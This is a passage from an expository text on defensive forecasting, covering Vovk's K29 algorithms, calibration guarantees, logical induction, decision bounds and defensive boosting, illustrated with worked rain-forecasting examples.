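If the stakes are tiny, the capital in a buying account is about 1 plus a small multiple of the errors made near its level. The capital in the matching selling account is about 1 minus the same amount. The two 1s cancel when Skeptic adds up his bets, and only the errors remain. Summing over all levels, his bet in round n is proportional to

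S(p) = K(p, p₁)(y₁ − p₁) + … + K(p, pₙ₋₁)(yₙ₋₁ − pₙ₋₁),

where K(p, p′) = exp(−(p − p′)²/4σ²). K is an example of a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. It is 1 if the two forecasts are equal and close to 0 if they are far apart.

To make use of the data, Forecaster chooses a kernel that compares pairs (p, x), so that a past round counts only if both its forecast and its data resemble today's. The algorithm is then:

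1. Read today's data x.
2. For any candidate forecast p, add up the past errors, each weighted by its similarity to (p, x). Call the sum S(p).
3. Announce a p for which S(p) = 0. If S is positive everywhere, announce 1, and if it is negative everywhere, announce 0.

Vovk and colleagues named the algorithm K29 after Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers, from which they later derived it more directly. To find p, Forecaster checks S at the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half in which S changes sign, and repeats. After ten steps he knows p to within a thousandth.

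The sum grows longer every round, which makes K29 slow on long records. Perdomo and Recht avoid this for kernels that depend on a fixed list of features of x and p. Forecaster keeps one running total of errors per feature, so the work per round does not grow.

### K29 on alternating rain

Suppose it rains on odd days and x indicates whether the day is odd or even. The kernel is exp(−(p − p′)²/0.04) for two days of the same parity, which corresponds to σ = 0.1, and 0 for two days of different parity.

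On day 1 there are no past errors, so S is 0 everywhere and Forecaster can choose any forecast. Suppose he picks 1/2 and it rains, so the error is +1/2. Day 2 is the first even day, so there are no similar past days and he picks 1/2 again. It stays dry, and the error is −1/2. On day 3 the only similar day is day 1, whose error makes S(p) positive for every p, so he announces 1. On day 4 the same reasoning gives 0. Both forecasts are exactly right and add no new errors, so he continues to announce 1 on odd days and 0 on even days.

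If day 9 then turns out dry, the forecast of 1 has an error of −1. On day 11 Forecaster has to balance this error against the error of +1/2 from day 1, which lowers the forecast from 1 to 0.72. This value is enough closer to 1/2 than to 1 that the smaller error gets twice the weight of the larger one, so the two cancel.

A variant, K29*, adds the term ½ − p to the sum when the similarity of a round to itself is 1. The extra term pulls every forecast towards 1/2. Here are the first eight forecasts of both:

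| Day | Weather | K29 | K29* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | dry | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wet | 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | dry | 0 | 0.31 |
| 5 | wet | 1 | 0.79 |
| 6 | dry | 0 | 0.21 |
| 7 | wet | 1 | 0.86 |
| 8 | dry | 0 | 0.14 |

The total squared loss is 0.50 for K29 and 0.81 for K29*, compared with 2 for always saying 1/2. K29* learns more slowly, but it never relies entirely on a single earlier day, and its guarantee is better by a factor of two. Neither algorithm has a list of experts to choose from. They can find the pattern this way only because x and the kernel encode the possibility that parity matters. If the kernel treats all rounds as equally similar, K29* first forecasts 1/2 and then forecasts whatever the weather was the day before.

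### The guarantee for K29*

The proof is short if all rounds count as equally similar. Let E be the total error so far. After a round with forecast p and outcome y, its square is

(E + y − p)² = E² + p(1 − p) + 2(E + ½ − p)(y − p).

Let E be the total error so far, meaning the sum of y − p over earlier rounds, where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. Because (y − p)² equals p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p), each round changes E² by p(1 − p) plus twice the gain of a Skeptic who buys E + ½ − p tickets. That bet is continuous in p, so Forecaster can choose p to keep the gain at or below 0. E² then grows by at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4, so the total error after N rounds is at most ½√N in absolute value, or 50 after 10,000 rounds.

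For a general kernel, each error becomes a vector instead of a number. Vovk multiplies y − p by a vector Φ(p, x) chosen so that the inner product of two such vectors is their kernel. The same algebra then shows that K29* guarantees

‖sum of (y − p)Φ(p, x)‖² ≤ sum of p(1 − p)‖Φ(p, x)‖²,

for every sequence and every number of rounds.

Vovk also proves that no Forecaster can guarantee a tighter bound. If y were 1 with probability p, the left side would grow on average by p(1 − p)‖Φ(p, x)‖². So at least one of the two outcomes raises it by at least that much, and Reality can always choose that outcome.

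### Calibration and resolution

A test assigns a weight f(p, x) to each round and adds up the weighted errors. K29* limits this sum for all the tests in a large class at once:

|sum of f(p, x)(y − p)| ≤ ½ c ‖f‖ √N.

Here c² is the largest similarity of any round to itself, and ‖f‖ grows as the weights change more sharply. If f depends only on p, the inequality is about calibration. If f depends only on x, the inequality is about resolution, for example whether the forecasts are right on average on odd days. If f depends on both, the inequality covers forecasts near a given p on days with data near a given x.

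That combined property is stronger than having the other two separately. Suppose east and west winds are equally common, and Forecaster says 40% and 60% equally often with each. With an east wind, it rains on half the days after either forecast. With a west wind, it rains on 30% of the days after a forecast of 40% and on 70% after a forecast of 60%. Over all days, it rains on 40% of those with a 40% forecast and 60% of those with a 60% forecast. For each wind, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 50%. But on days with an east wind, his forecasts carry no information about rain. K29* can exclude this, because a test may single out forecasts of 60% with an east wind.

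Vovk works out the calibration bound for a particular kernel on forecasts, under which ‖f‖² is the squared average of f plus the average of its squared slope, and c² = 4/3. To test forecasts near the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, let f be 1 between 0.42 and 0.48, and let it fall in a straight line to 0 at 0.38 and at 0.52. The slope on each edge is 25 over a width of 0.04, so the two edges contribute 2 × 0.04 × 625 = 50. The average of f is 0.1, which adds 0.01. With 10,000 rounds, the total weighted error is at most

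√(50.01 × 10,000 / 3) ≈ 408.

If 5,000 forecasts fall between 0.42 and 0.48 and no others come near the interval, the frequency of rain on those days is within 0.08 of the average forecast. If only 400 fall there, the bound allows an average error of 1 and is uninformative. After a million rounds the bound is 4,083, a tenth as large per round. The guarantee is therefore weak for a year of daily weather forecasts, but it has no unspecified constants and holds for every sequence.

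The sum of p(1 − p) is the variance that the total error would have if the outcomes were independent coin tosses with the announced probabilities. When all rounds count as similar, K29* therefore keeps the total error within one standard deviation forever. Oddly, the total error of true probabilities exceeds that limit about a third of the time and, by the law of the iterated logarithm, eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of it.

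Vovk calls this the puzzle of the iterated logarithm. He has little doubt that true probabilities are more useful than anything an algorithm produces, so they must be better in some other respect, but he can't say which. One difference is that K29* forecasts violate the law of the iterated logarithm whenever the sum of p(1 − p) grows without limit, because their errors are too small. A Skeptic who bets on that law could get rich from them. But a user of the forecasts has no obvious reason to mind, so this doesn't solve the puzzle.

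### Why the counterexamples do no harm

K29* is deterministic, but the counterexamples of Oakes and Dawid don't contradict its guarantee, because they rely on tests with sharp boundaries. Vovk and colleagues show that a defensive Forecaster's forecasts against Dawid's opponent converge to 0.5 if the tests cover every neighbourhood of every forecast.

Suppose the forecaster alternates between 0.4999 and 0.5, and the opponent makes it rain after every 0.4999 and keeps it dry after every 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, a test that counts only forecasts below 0.5 has a total error of about 2,500, because it rains on 5,000 of those days and the forecasts imply about 2,500. A second test gives each forecast a weight that falls steadily from 1 at 0.49 to 0 at 0.51. The two forecasts then get weights of 0.505 and 0.5, so the weighted errors almost cancel and total about 13. The K29* bound for this test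 is 409.

A continuous test can separate 0.4999 from 0.5 only with a slope of 10,000. The bound for a test that steep is 5,774, so the total error of 2,500 doesn't violate it. With enough rounds, the bound would become useful for this test too, and Forecaster would have to move his forecasts even closer to 0.5.

Vovk and Shafer argue that sharp tests are unreasonable because nobody can carry them out. A computer that reads a real number digit by digit may see 0.4999… and never learn whether the number is below 0.5. In general, a computer can evaluate a function of a real number only if the function is continuous. The argument is strong for forecasts of unlimited precision, but real forecasters round their numbers. If a weather service publishes only whole percentages, anyone can check whether a forecast is below 50%, and the rounded forecasts aren't guaranteed to pass a test based on that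 check.

### Randomizing instead

In 2006 Vovk described continuity and randomization as the two "cheats" that get around Dawid's example. Vovk and Shafer's theorem allows Skeptic any bounded bet, continuous or not, provided he announces it before Forecaster moves.

Their game adds a player called Random Number Generator. Each round, Forecaster announces a probability distribution over possible forecasts, Reality chooses the outcome, and Random Number Generator then draws the forecast. Forecaster starts with 1 unit of his own capital and may bet on the draw at the odds his distribution defines, and if he gets rich, Random Number Generator was not drawing at random.

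The proof is a version of Hart's minimax argument for a single round. If Reality makes it rain with a known probability q, Forecaster can announce q and Skeptic's expected gain is 0. By the minimax theorem, some distribution over a fine grid of forecasts keeps Skeptic's expected gain below any chosen positive amount, whether it rains or not. Forecaster uses that distribution and places a bet that pays him almost exactly what Skeptic gains. The rules allow this bet because it is fair or slightly unfavourable to Forecaster.

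Forecaster can therefore ensure, for any ε above 0, that Skeptic's capital never exceeds 1 + ε times Forecaster's. If the generator works properly, Ville's theorem implies that the chance of Forecaster ever multiplying his money by 20 is at most 5%, so the chance of Skeptic ever multiplying his by more than 20(1 + ε) is also at most 5%.

Forecaster needs very little randomness for this. Vovk's 2007 paper derives the randomized theorem from the continuous one by blurring Skeptic's bet, which turns each jump into a steep slope. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise, and the blurred bet runs from +1 at 0.4998 to −1 at 0.5. The blurred bet is 0 halfway between these forecasts, so Forecaster announces each with probability 1/2. Skeptic's expected gain is then 0.0001, whether or not it rains. Without randomization, Reality could let him gain 0.5.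 For a yes-or-no outcome, two neighbouring forecasts are always enough, and they can be as close together as Forecaster likes.

The possible forecasts can't stay a fixed distance apart. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) considers a Forecaster whose possible forecasts always lie at least Δ apart. Reality makes the day dry if Forecaster is more likely than not to choose a forecast above 0.5, and wet otherwise. She needs to know his distribution but not the forecast he draws. A Skeptic who may also bet against the random number generator can then increase his capital without limit. On some of the resulting sequences, either the forecasts above 0.5 or the rest have a total error of at least Δ/4 per round, infinitely often.

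With forecasts in whole percentages, Δ is 0.01 and the error is 0.0025 per round, or 25 over 10,000 rounds. Chance alone could produce an error of 50 or so over the same period, and the two would become equal only after about 40,000 rounds. The limit therefore matters more to the theory than to anyone who publishes daily forecasts to the nearest percent. Forecasts in steps of ten points face a limit ten times larger, which would show after a few hundred rounds.

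The choice between the two routes depends partly on whether Reality sees the forecast before she moves. The continuous defence works with certainty even if she does, but only for tests that vary continuously with the forecast. Randomization also handles discontinuous tests, but its guarantee has a small chance of failing, and Reality must either not see the random draw or not respond to it.

### How K29 behaves on data

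The theorems show that K29 passes its tests, but not how its forecasts compare with those of ordinary methods. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer ran it on artificial data alongside Laplace's rule, which forecasts the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of rounds so far plus two. Laplace's rule is a sensible choice if the data are i.i.d. K29 was given no data x, and its kernel was narrow, with σ = 0.01.

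On 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the forecasts from Laplace's rule and K29 were almost indistinguishable. The sequence then continued with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. Laplace's rule weighs all past rounds equally, so its forecast fell only to about 0.25 by the end of the zeros and rose only to about 0.5 by the end of the ones. K29's forecast fell fairly quickly after the zeros began. When the ones began, it rose again but stayed for a while near 0.5, the chance of a 1 in the initial random bits.

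This evidence is encouraging but thin. It comes from a single made-up sequence, with changes far more abrupt than those in most real data, and Laplace's rule is easy to beat when the frequency changes. A pool of experts that included forecasters relying mainly on recent outcomes would also have adapted.

*Experiments with the K29 algorithm* (Vovk, 2004) tests the algorithm on real data, using one standard benchmark data set. Vovk and colleagues summarize the result by saying that K29 "performs well" there. The *Working Papers* list that Vovk and Shafer maintain for the Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance project includes 14 papers on defensive forecasting, the latest from 2009. Judging by their summaries, this is the only one devoted to experiments, so the case for the method rests almost entirely on its guarantees.

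Interest has since revived because of those guarantees. Perdomo and Recht derive near-optimal algorithms for calibration, prediction with expert advice and conformal prediction, all by finding a p at which past errors balance. The forecasts can also guide decisions, with a separate guarantee for that use.

### Pricing mathematical statements

Takemura's proof finds one price at which one gambler can't win. *Logical Induction* (2016) does the same for infinitely many prices of mathematical statements at once. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues summarize the theory in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

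The problem is how to assign probabilities to statements that are already true or false but not yet settled. The billionth digit of π is either 7 or not, so ordinary probability theory gives the statement that it is 7 a probability of 0 or 1, but someone who hasn't done the calculation might reasonably say 10%.

The theory treats each statement as a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner sets a price for every share each day, and anyone may buy or sell at that price, while a separate process proves more and more statements. *Logical Induction* (2016) calls the prices a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficiently computable if its computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of days. Because many statements are never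 settled, the definition values a trader's holdings in every way consistent with what the process has proved so far.

The construction uses several steps from Skeptic's game. There are only countably many efficient traders, so the reasoner can list them, cap what each may lose, and merge them into a single trader that gives each a small share of the capital. A trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. The reasoner then looks for prices at which the combined trader can't profit.

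With many statements to price, the reasoner needs a fixed point, because the argument about signs is not enough. One rule for adjusting the prices raises each price by the number of shares that the combined trader wants to buy, lowers it by the number he wants to sell, and stops at 0 or 1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a given statement, buys it at 1, or sells it at 0. He can't gain from any of these, just as in Takemura's three cases. The actual algorithm finds such prices only approximately, with errors that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

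This single condition has many consequences. The prices become consistent probabilities in the limit. If no efficient method can predict certain digits of π, the price of a share that pays if such a digit is 7 settles near 10%, since otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying or selling such shares. If an efficient method can generate a series of provable statements, the market eventually prices them near 1 long before they are proved.

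A logical inductor also faces a version of Dawid's opponent. In a rich enough formal language, someone can write a statement that is true exactly if its own price today is below 1/2, so the outcome goes against whatever price the inductor sets. If someone writes one such statement for every day, the prices converge to 1/2. Traders then can't profit from the difference between prices slightly below 1/2 and prices slightly above it, because their orders must vary continuously with the price.

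Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, brings the method back from logic to forecasting and notes that it is related to defensive forecasting. Kosoy's Forecaster announces a distribution over the whole infinite future, whereas K29 gives only a single probability for the next outcome. The distribution sets prices at which a countable set of gamblers makes no joint profit.

The gamblers bet on partial regularities. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no pattern and may even depend on the forecasts. A rule then describes half of the bits, even though no complete model describes the sequence. Kosoy proves that if the environment obeys any rule on a countable list, the forecasts will almost surely come to obey it too, including for outcomes several steps ahead. As with K29 on alternating rain, someone has to put the rule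 on the list, but the method needs no i.i.d. assumption.

These results hold only in the limit. Prices could be absurd for the first billion days and still satisfy the definition of a logical inductor, whereas K29* gives a figure for a finite number of rounds, such as 408 after 10,000. The known algorithm for logical induction is also far too slow to use, because it has to simulate an ever-growing list of traders and search for prices that defeat all of them together.

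## From surviving bets to good decisions, 2005 to 2026

Defensive forecasts are numbers that a given gambler can't exploit, but someone deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors wants a decision that turns out well. Vovk showed in 2005 and 2006 that forecasts that pass the right tests also lead to good decisions, again without any assumption about Reality.

### Decisions, statements and frequencies

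In his 2006 paper, Vovk distinguishes three kinds of prediction. Decisions can be good or bad but never true or false, and a loss function measures how good they are. Statements about reality can be false, and observers can test and reject them. Probability forecasts are statements of this kind, and Skeptic's capital measures the evidence against them. Vovk places frequentist predictions between decisions and statements. They succeed if they match observed frequencies, as calibrated forecasts do.

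Learning theorists often call something a "prediction" when it is plainly a decision. In Cover's investment game, a player divides his money among several stocks each day, and his loss is minus the natural logarithm of the factor by which the money grows. If he puts 60% into a stock that doubles and 40% into one that doesn't move, the factor is 1.6 and his loss is −0.47. Tomorrow's prices can't show that a 60/40 split was false, because the split isn't a claim about them.

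Vovk treats statements as the most fundamental of the three. A Forecaster who defends against a well-chosen test, as K29 does, makes forecasts that match frequencies. The new step in 2005 and 2006 was to go from matching frequencies to making decisions.

### Acting on the forecast

The recipe is to take the decision with the smallest expected loss under the forecast p. Let D be a rival rule that turns the data x into a decision. Forecaster does almost as well as D for the following reasons:

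1. His actual total loss is close to the total loss he expected under his own forecasts.
2. Under those forecasts, his decisions have an expected loss no larger than the rival's, because he chose them to minimize it.
3. The rival's actual total loss is close to its expected total loss under the same forecasts.

Step 2 is true by construction. For the other two, define the exposure of a decision as its loss if the event happens minus its loss if it doesn't. The actual loss then differs from the expected loss by exactly

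exposure × (y − p).

Step 1 therefore holds if the forecast errors nearly cancel when weighted by the exposure of Forecaster's own decisions, and step 3 holds if they nearly cancel when weighted by the exposure of the rival's decisions. The rival's decision depends only on x, so step 3 depends on the forecasts' resolution. Forecaster's decisions also depend on the forecast, but step 1 needs only one particular test.

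Suppose the loss is squared, so Forecaster's best decision is to announce p itself. He says 80% on 100 days, of which 78 are wet, and 30% on another 100, of which 33 are wet. The rival says 60% every day.

| | Expected total loss under the forecasts | Actual total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 37 | 39.4 |
| Rival | 50 | 49.8 |

Forecaster loses 2.4 more than he expected and the rival loses 0.2 less, but these deviations are small compared with the expected gap of 13. If the rival's decisions were close to Forecaster's, the expected gap would be tiny and the deviations would determine which of them loses less, so the guarantee depends on how large the deviations can get.

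### The √N bound

In *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function*, Vovk limits both deviations with a single defensive forecaster. Let x be a number, such as the air pressure, and let two readings x and x′ have similarity ½ exp(−|x − x′|). For squared loss, the exposure of the decision p is 1 − 2p, so Forecaster represents each round by a vector with one part for this exposure and one for x. The squared length of the vector is (1 − 2p)² + ½.

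By the K29* guarantee, the squared length of the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its forecast error, grows by at most p(1 − p)((1 − 2p)² + ½) per round. This is never more than 9/64, so after N rounds the sum has length at most (3/8)√N. Forecaster's own deviation is one component of the sum, so it can't exceed (3/8)√N. The rival's deviation is at most that figure times the norm of 2D − 1. Adding the two gives

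Forecaster's loss ≤ D's loss + (3/8)(‖2D − 1‖ + 1)√N

for every sequence, every N and every rule D at once. The squared norm ‖f‖² is the integral of f² plus the integral of its squared slope, so steep rules have large norms. For absolute loss the constant is 0.61 instead of 3/8. For logarithmic loss it is 0.7, and the norm is that of the log-odds ln(D/(1 − D)).

As an example, measure pressure in units of 10 hectopascals, with readings between 950 and 1,050. The rival forecasts a 90% chance of rain at low pressure and 10% at high pressure, and switches from one to the other in a straight line centred on 1,000. Beyond the range of the readings, its forecasts return to 50% over another 10 hectopascals. The guarantee depends on how fast the rule switches:

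| Width of the switch, in hectopascals | Norm of 2D − 1 | Largest excess loss in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 147 |
| 0.2 | 11.7 | 475 |
| 0.002 | 113 | 4,280 |

Always forecasting 1/2 loses 2,500 in 10,000 rounds, so the last guarantee is worthless until the game is much longer. If the rule jumps, its norm is infinite and the guarantee never applies. Even 147 is much worse than the guarantee of 3.45 for competing with 1,000 experts under squared loss. In return, Forecaster competes with infinitely many rules without listing any of them.

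The 2006 paper extends the bound to outcomes with more than two values and to other convex losses. One obstacle is that defensive forecasting needs everything to vary continuously with the forecast, but the best decision can jump. Under absolute loss, it is 0 if the forecast is 49.9% and 1 if it is 50.1%. Vovk compares the forecaster at exactly 50% to Buridan's ass, who had to choose between equally attractive options. The remedy is to choose approximately optimal decisions. If Forecaster's decision moves linearly from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 49% to 51%, his expected loss rises by at most 0.0025 a round.

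If the only options are to take an umbrella or leave it at home, Forecaster cannot move gradually from one to the other, so he has to randomize. Vovk expects this to be rare, since randomizing matters only when very different decisions have nearly equal expected losses. A neutral Reality has no reason to keep creating such cases, although a hostile one does.

### Why the rivals must be continuous

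With a suitable kernel, such as the bell-curve kernel, rules of finite norm can approximate every continuous rule to any accuracy. Vovk uses such kernels to construct a universally consistent strategy, whose long-run average loss is no larger than that of any continuous rule. The data and outcomes must stay within some bounded region, but Forecaster doesn't need to know the region in advance. He guesses one and starts again with a larger one whenever the data or outcomes fall outside it.

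No strategy can do this for rules that jump, because Reality can use a version of her attack on threshold rules. She contradicts every forecast, then raises x after a dry day and lowers it after a wet one. The first change is 1/3, and each later one is a third of the one before:

| Day | x | Forecast of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | dry |
| 2 | 0.333 | 25% | wet |
| 3 | 0.222 | 45% | wet |
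| 4 | 0.185 | 70% | dry |
| 5 | 0.198 | … | … |

As before, a threshold rule is right every day, here the one that jumps at c, the limit of x. A continuous rule can't do this, because its forecasts become almost the same every day as x approaches c. From day 5 on, every x is within 0.007 of c.

Boundedness matters for a similar reason. If x is the day number, some continuous rule gives the right answer every day, whatever the weather, because the days are far enough apart for the rule to change between them. If x is the entire past record, Forecaster can't compete even with simple classes of rules. Vovk calls the data space a bottleneck. Someone has to compress the past into a limited number of quantities before a guarantee of this kind is possible.

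Stone's 1977 definition of consistency, for i.i.d. data, needs neither condition. It compares the forecaster with every rule, continuous or not, and puts no bound on x. According to Vovk, the i.i.d. assumption supplies both conditions, because continuous rules can approximate any rule under a fixed distribution, and any distribution puts nearly all its probability in some bounded region. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, a rule that jumps at c and a continuous rule that makes the same change gradually between c − 0.01 and c + 0.01 disagree on only 2% of days. If Reality chooses each x herself, she can keep x within 0.01 of c and make the two rules disagree every day.

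### The same forecasts as the Aggregating Algorithm

The √N bound is weak against a short list of experts, because under squared loss the Aggregating Algorithm keeps regret against M experts to at most (ln M)/2, however many rounds are played. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, proved that defensive forecasting gives the same bound if Skeptic uses a different test.

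Skeptic opens an account of 1/M for each expert. In every round he tries to multiply each account by

exp(2 × (Forecaster's loss − expert's loss)),

so an account grows when its expert beats Forecaster. He can afford this at the odds Forecaster sets, because the average of the factor under p is never more than 1. If p is 0.5 and the expert says 0.9, the factor is 1.62 on a wet day and 0.33 on a dry one, with an average of 0.97.

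The factor varies continuously with p, so Forecaster can keep Skeptic's total capital at or below 1, as in Takemura's theorem, and each account then stays at or below 1 too. If R is the regret against one expert, that expert's account holds exp(2R)/M, so R is at most (ln M)/2.

Chernov and colleagues then proved that the two methods, although they come from different ideas, allow exactly the same forecasts. Suppose two equally weighted experts forecast 0 and 1. Under squared loss, Skeptic's capital doesn't rise for any forecast between 0.468 and 0.532, and the Aggregating Algorithm permits exactly the same range. With finitely many possible outcomes, the Aggregating Algorithm works whenever the defensive method does, and the converse holds under some technical conditions on the loss.

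Vovk notes that the bound would be four times as large if Forecaster kept the same kind of exponential weights but announced the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. For 1,000 experts, it would be about 13.8 instead of 3.45. For infinite classes of rules, Chernov and colleagues report that the known bounds for defensive forecasting are better for large classes, such as many of those defined by a norm like the one above, and that the Aggregating Algorithm does better on small classes of very smooth functions.

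### Experts who react, and several losses at once

The defensive proof also works, almost unchanged, for an expert whose advice depends on what Forecaster is about to say. In Vovk's example, people tend to give forecasts too close to 0 or 1, so an expert can offer a correction such as "whatever you say, move it a fifth of the way towards 50%".

Suppose that Forecaster competes with ten such corrections, so that his regret against each is at most (ln 10)/2, or 1.15. If he said 95% on 100 days and it rained on 85 of them, he would lose 13.75 on those days. The correction would have changed his forecast to 86% and lost 12.76, which is 0.99 less. After another 100 days like these his regret would be 1.98, which the bound rules out unless he has done better than the correction on other days. So he can't go on making a mistake that one of the ten corrections would fix.

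The correction has to be continuous in the forecast, because otherwise an expert could always contradict Forecaster and would lose nothing if Reality did the same. Vovk wrote in 2007 that it wasn't clear whether the Aggregating Algorithm could handle experts who react to the forecast. Chernov and colleagues showed that it can, if Forecaster solves an equation in which his own forecast appears on both sides. So on this point the defensive method is more convenient but not more powerful.

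Defensive forecasting may have a more lasting advantage when nobody knows which loss matters. Skeptic can open two accounts for every expert, one that tracks logarithmic loss and one that tracks squared loss. The same forecasts then satisfy a regret bound for each loss, and the bounds are what they would be with twice as many experts. With 1,000 experts, the bound rises from 6.9 to 7.6 under logarithmic loss and from 3.45 to 3.8 under squared loss. Chernov and colleagues did not know whether the Aggregating Algorithm could be adapted to this case.

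### The comparison class returns

The Skeptic-based approach is supposed to differ from prediction with expert advice because Forecaster needs no class of rival strategies to play against Skeptic. This holds when the goal is to limit Skeptic's capital, but if the goal is to make good decisions, the choice of tests brings back a comparison class. This is clear in the proof that matches the Aggregating Algorithm, where each of Skeptic's accounts belongs to an expert.

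The class of rivals is less explicit in the √N bound. Forecaster names no rivals there, but his choice of the data x and a kernel determines the norm of every rule. When rain alternates, for example, the bound against the rule "rain on odd days" depends heavily on that choice.

- If x is the day number, the rule has to swing from one extreme to the other every day. The norm of 2D − 1 grows like 2.08√N, so the bound on Forecaster's excess loss grows like 0.78N. Always forecasting 1/2 loses only 0.25N, so the bound is useless however long the game lasts.
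- If x is 1 on odd days and 0 on even days, the smallest norm that such a rule can have is about 2.5. The excess loss is at most 132 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.013 a round.

As with K29, the pattern is within cheap reach only if someone has coded parity into the data.

A rule's norm acts like an expert's starting weight in a Bayesian mixture, with a large norm corresponding to a small weight. Forecaster can still compete with a rule that has a large norm, but its excess loss is larger and it needs more rounds to catch up. Universal consistency has a similar limitation. It covers every continuous rule, but no single number of rounds is enough to catch up with all of them.

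So the approaches differ more in how they describe the class of competitors than in what they guarantee about losses. A list of experts suits a few rival forecasters who may behave in any way, while a kernel suits a very large family of similar rules. The kernel method's forecasts can also be used for other purposes, because they are probabilities rather than decisions made for one loss function.

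Both approaches also assume that decisions don't affect what happens later. Vovk shows that without this assumption, even perfect forecasts aren't enough for good decisions. His example can be retold with a shop owner who believes that no customers come on Mondays. Staying closed costs 1, opening to an empty shop costs 2, and opening to a full one costs nothing. Customers come exactly when the shop is open. The owner stays closed, nobody comes, and the forecast of no customers is right every week. Staying closed is optimal given the forecast, but it costs him 1 every Monday, while opening would cost nothing. Vovk concludes that anyone testing a theory in such a setting can't just bet imaginary money against it, and must sometimes act against its advice.

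### Forecasts that pass for the truth

Work on defensive forecasting revived in the 2020s around outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. Forecasts are outcome indistinguishable, relative to a set of tests, if the tests give nearly the same results on the actual outcomes as on outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities.

Perdomo and Recht show how it follows from defensive forecasting. Let f be any quantity that depends on the data, the forecast and the outcome, such as a cost. Because y is 0 or 1, the actual value of f differs from its expected value under p by

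(f if the event happens − f if it doesn't) × (y − p).

The exposure identity for losses is a special case. If the first factor is a combination of the features that Forecaster defends on, his guarantee limits the sum of these differences. Suppose an insurer pays 1 unit for every wet weekend day, and Forecaster defends on two features, a constant and an indicator for weekends. After 10,000 days, the insurer's total payout differs by at most 141 units from the total calculated from the forecasts. The guarantee does not cover a policy that pays only in summer, because summer is not one of the features.

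Perdomo and Recht describe the probabilities as bookkeeping. The outcomes don't have to be random, and Reality may even see the forecast before choosing the outcome. So indistinguishability is only as demanding as its tests. If the constant is the only feature, even a rule that uses the last outcome as the next forecast passes.

The idea is useful when many people rely on one forecast. Suppose a cyclist rates the inconvenience of taking a coat at 1 and of getting wet without it at 10, and so takes the coat when the chance of rain is above 10%. A wedding planner with different ratings moves indoors above 40%. For the cyclist, step 1 of the decision argument requires the forecasts to be unbiased on the days when they are at most 10%. For the planner, it requires the same at 40%. A Forecaster can include both tests, or tests for a range of thresholds, without asking anyone for their ratings.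 Because the thresholds are sharp, he must blur them or randomize.

An omnipredictor is a predictor that, for every loss in a large family, lets a user who acts on its forecasts do nearly as well as the best rule in a comparison class under that loss. The comparison class is specified explicitly, and the guarantee is much like that of Chernov and colleagues, but it covers a family of losses instead of two.

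### Defensive Boosting

The most recent result applies the decision argument to boosting, the practice of combining many weak rules into a strong one. Online gradient boosting does nearly as well, on every sequence, as the best weighted combination of the weak rules, but even that combination may be poor. Online weak-to-strong boosting drives the error towards zero if, for every weighting of the rounds that isn't concentrated on a few of them, some weak rule beats chance by a fixed margin. If this condition fails, it guarantees little. Noarov and Roth published an algorithm in 2026, the Defensive Booster, that has both guarantees.

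Forecasts range from −1 (certainly dry) to 1 (certainly wet). Two tests, which the paper calls auditors, play Skeptic's role. One bets that the forecast errors are correlated with some weak rule, using an online learning algorithm's current guess h at that rule. The other checks self-orthogonality, the substitute for calibration, by betting that the errors are correlated with the forecasts. The forecasting algorithm keeps a weight for each auditor and chooses the forecast m at which the combined bet is 0. For example, if h is 0.3 with weight 0.4, and the second auditor bets −0.5 × m with weight 0.6, the combined bet is 0.12 − 0.3m. This is 0 at m = 0.4, a 70% chance of rain. If the combined bet has the same sign for every m, the forecast is 1 or −1, as in Takemura's proof.

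The first guarantee follows from the same decision argument. Self-orthogonality gives step 1, and small correlation between the errors and the weak rules gives step 3 for every combination of those rules. The excess loss per round again depends on the size of the rival combination. Over T rounds it shrinks like Λ/√T, where Λ is the sum of the absolute weights in that combination.

The second guarantee comes from weighting each round by the size of Forecaster's miss, so that a 70% forecast of rain gets a weight of 0.3 on a wet day and 0.7 on a dry one. Under these weights, the agreement between a weak rule and the outcomes equals the correlation between the rule and the forecast errors. The first auditor keeps that correlation small, so no weak rule does much better than chance on the rounds where Forecaster does badly. If he keeps missing, the weights show that the condition for weak-to-strong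 boosting fails, so his misses must become rare whenever the condition holds. With a margin of γ, he needs on the order of 1/(γ²ε) rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to bring his average miss below ε.

Noarov and Roth compared the Defensive Booster, which runs one weak learner, with online gradient boosting and three weak-to-strong methods, which run 100 learners each. They also tested an exponential-weights combination of those four methods, with 400 learners in total, and two methods without boosting. They fixed all settings in advance and did not tune them for each data set.

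Two of the artificial data sets favour opposite traditions. One has 200 yes-or-no rules in 100 opposite pairs. One rule in each pair is useful, but the algorithms aren't told which. All 100 useful rules are right on half of the rounds, and exactly 58 are right on the rest. A majority vote of the useful rules is therefore never wrong, but any fixed weighted combination used as a forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.086. Over 3,000 rounds, the Defensive Booster made errors on 0.26% of rounds, the weak-to-strong methods on 0.41% to 0.68%, and gradient boosting on 3.3%.

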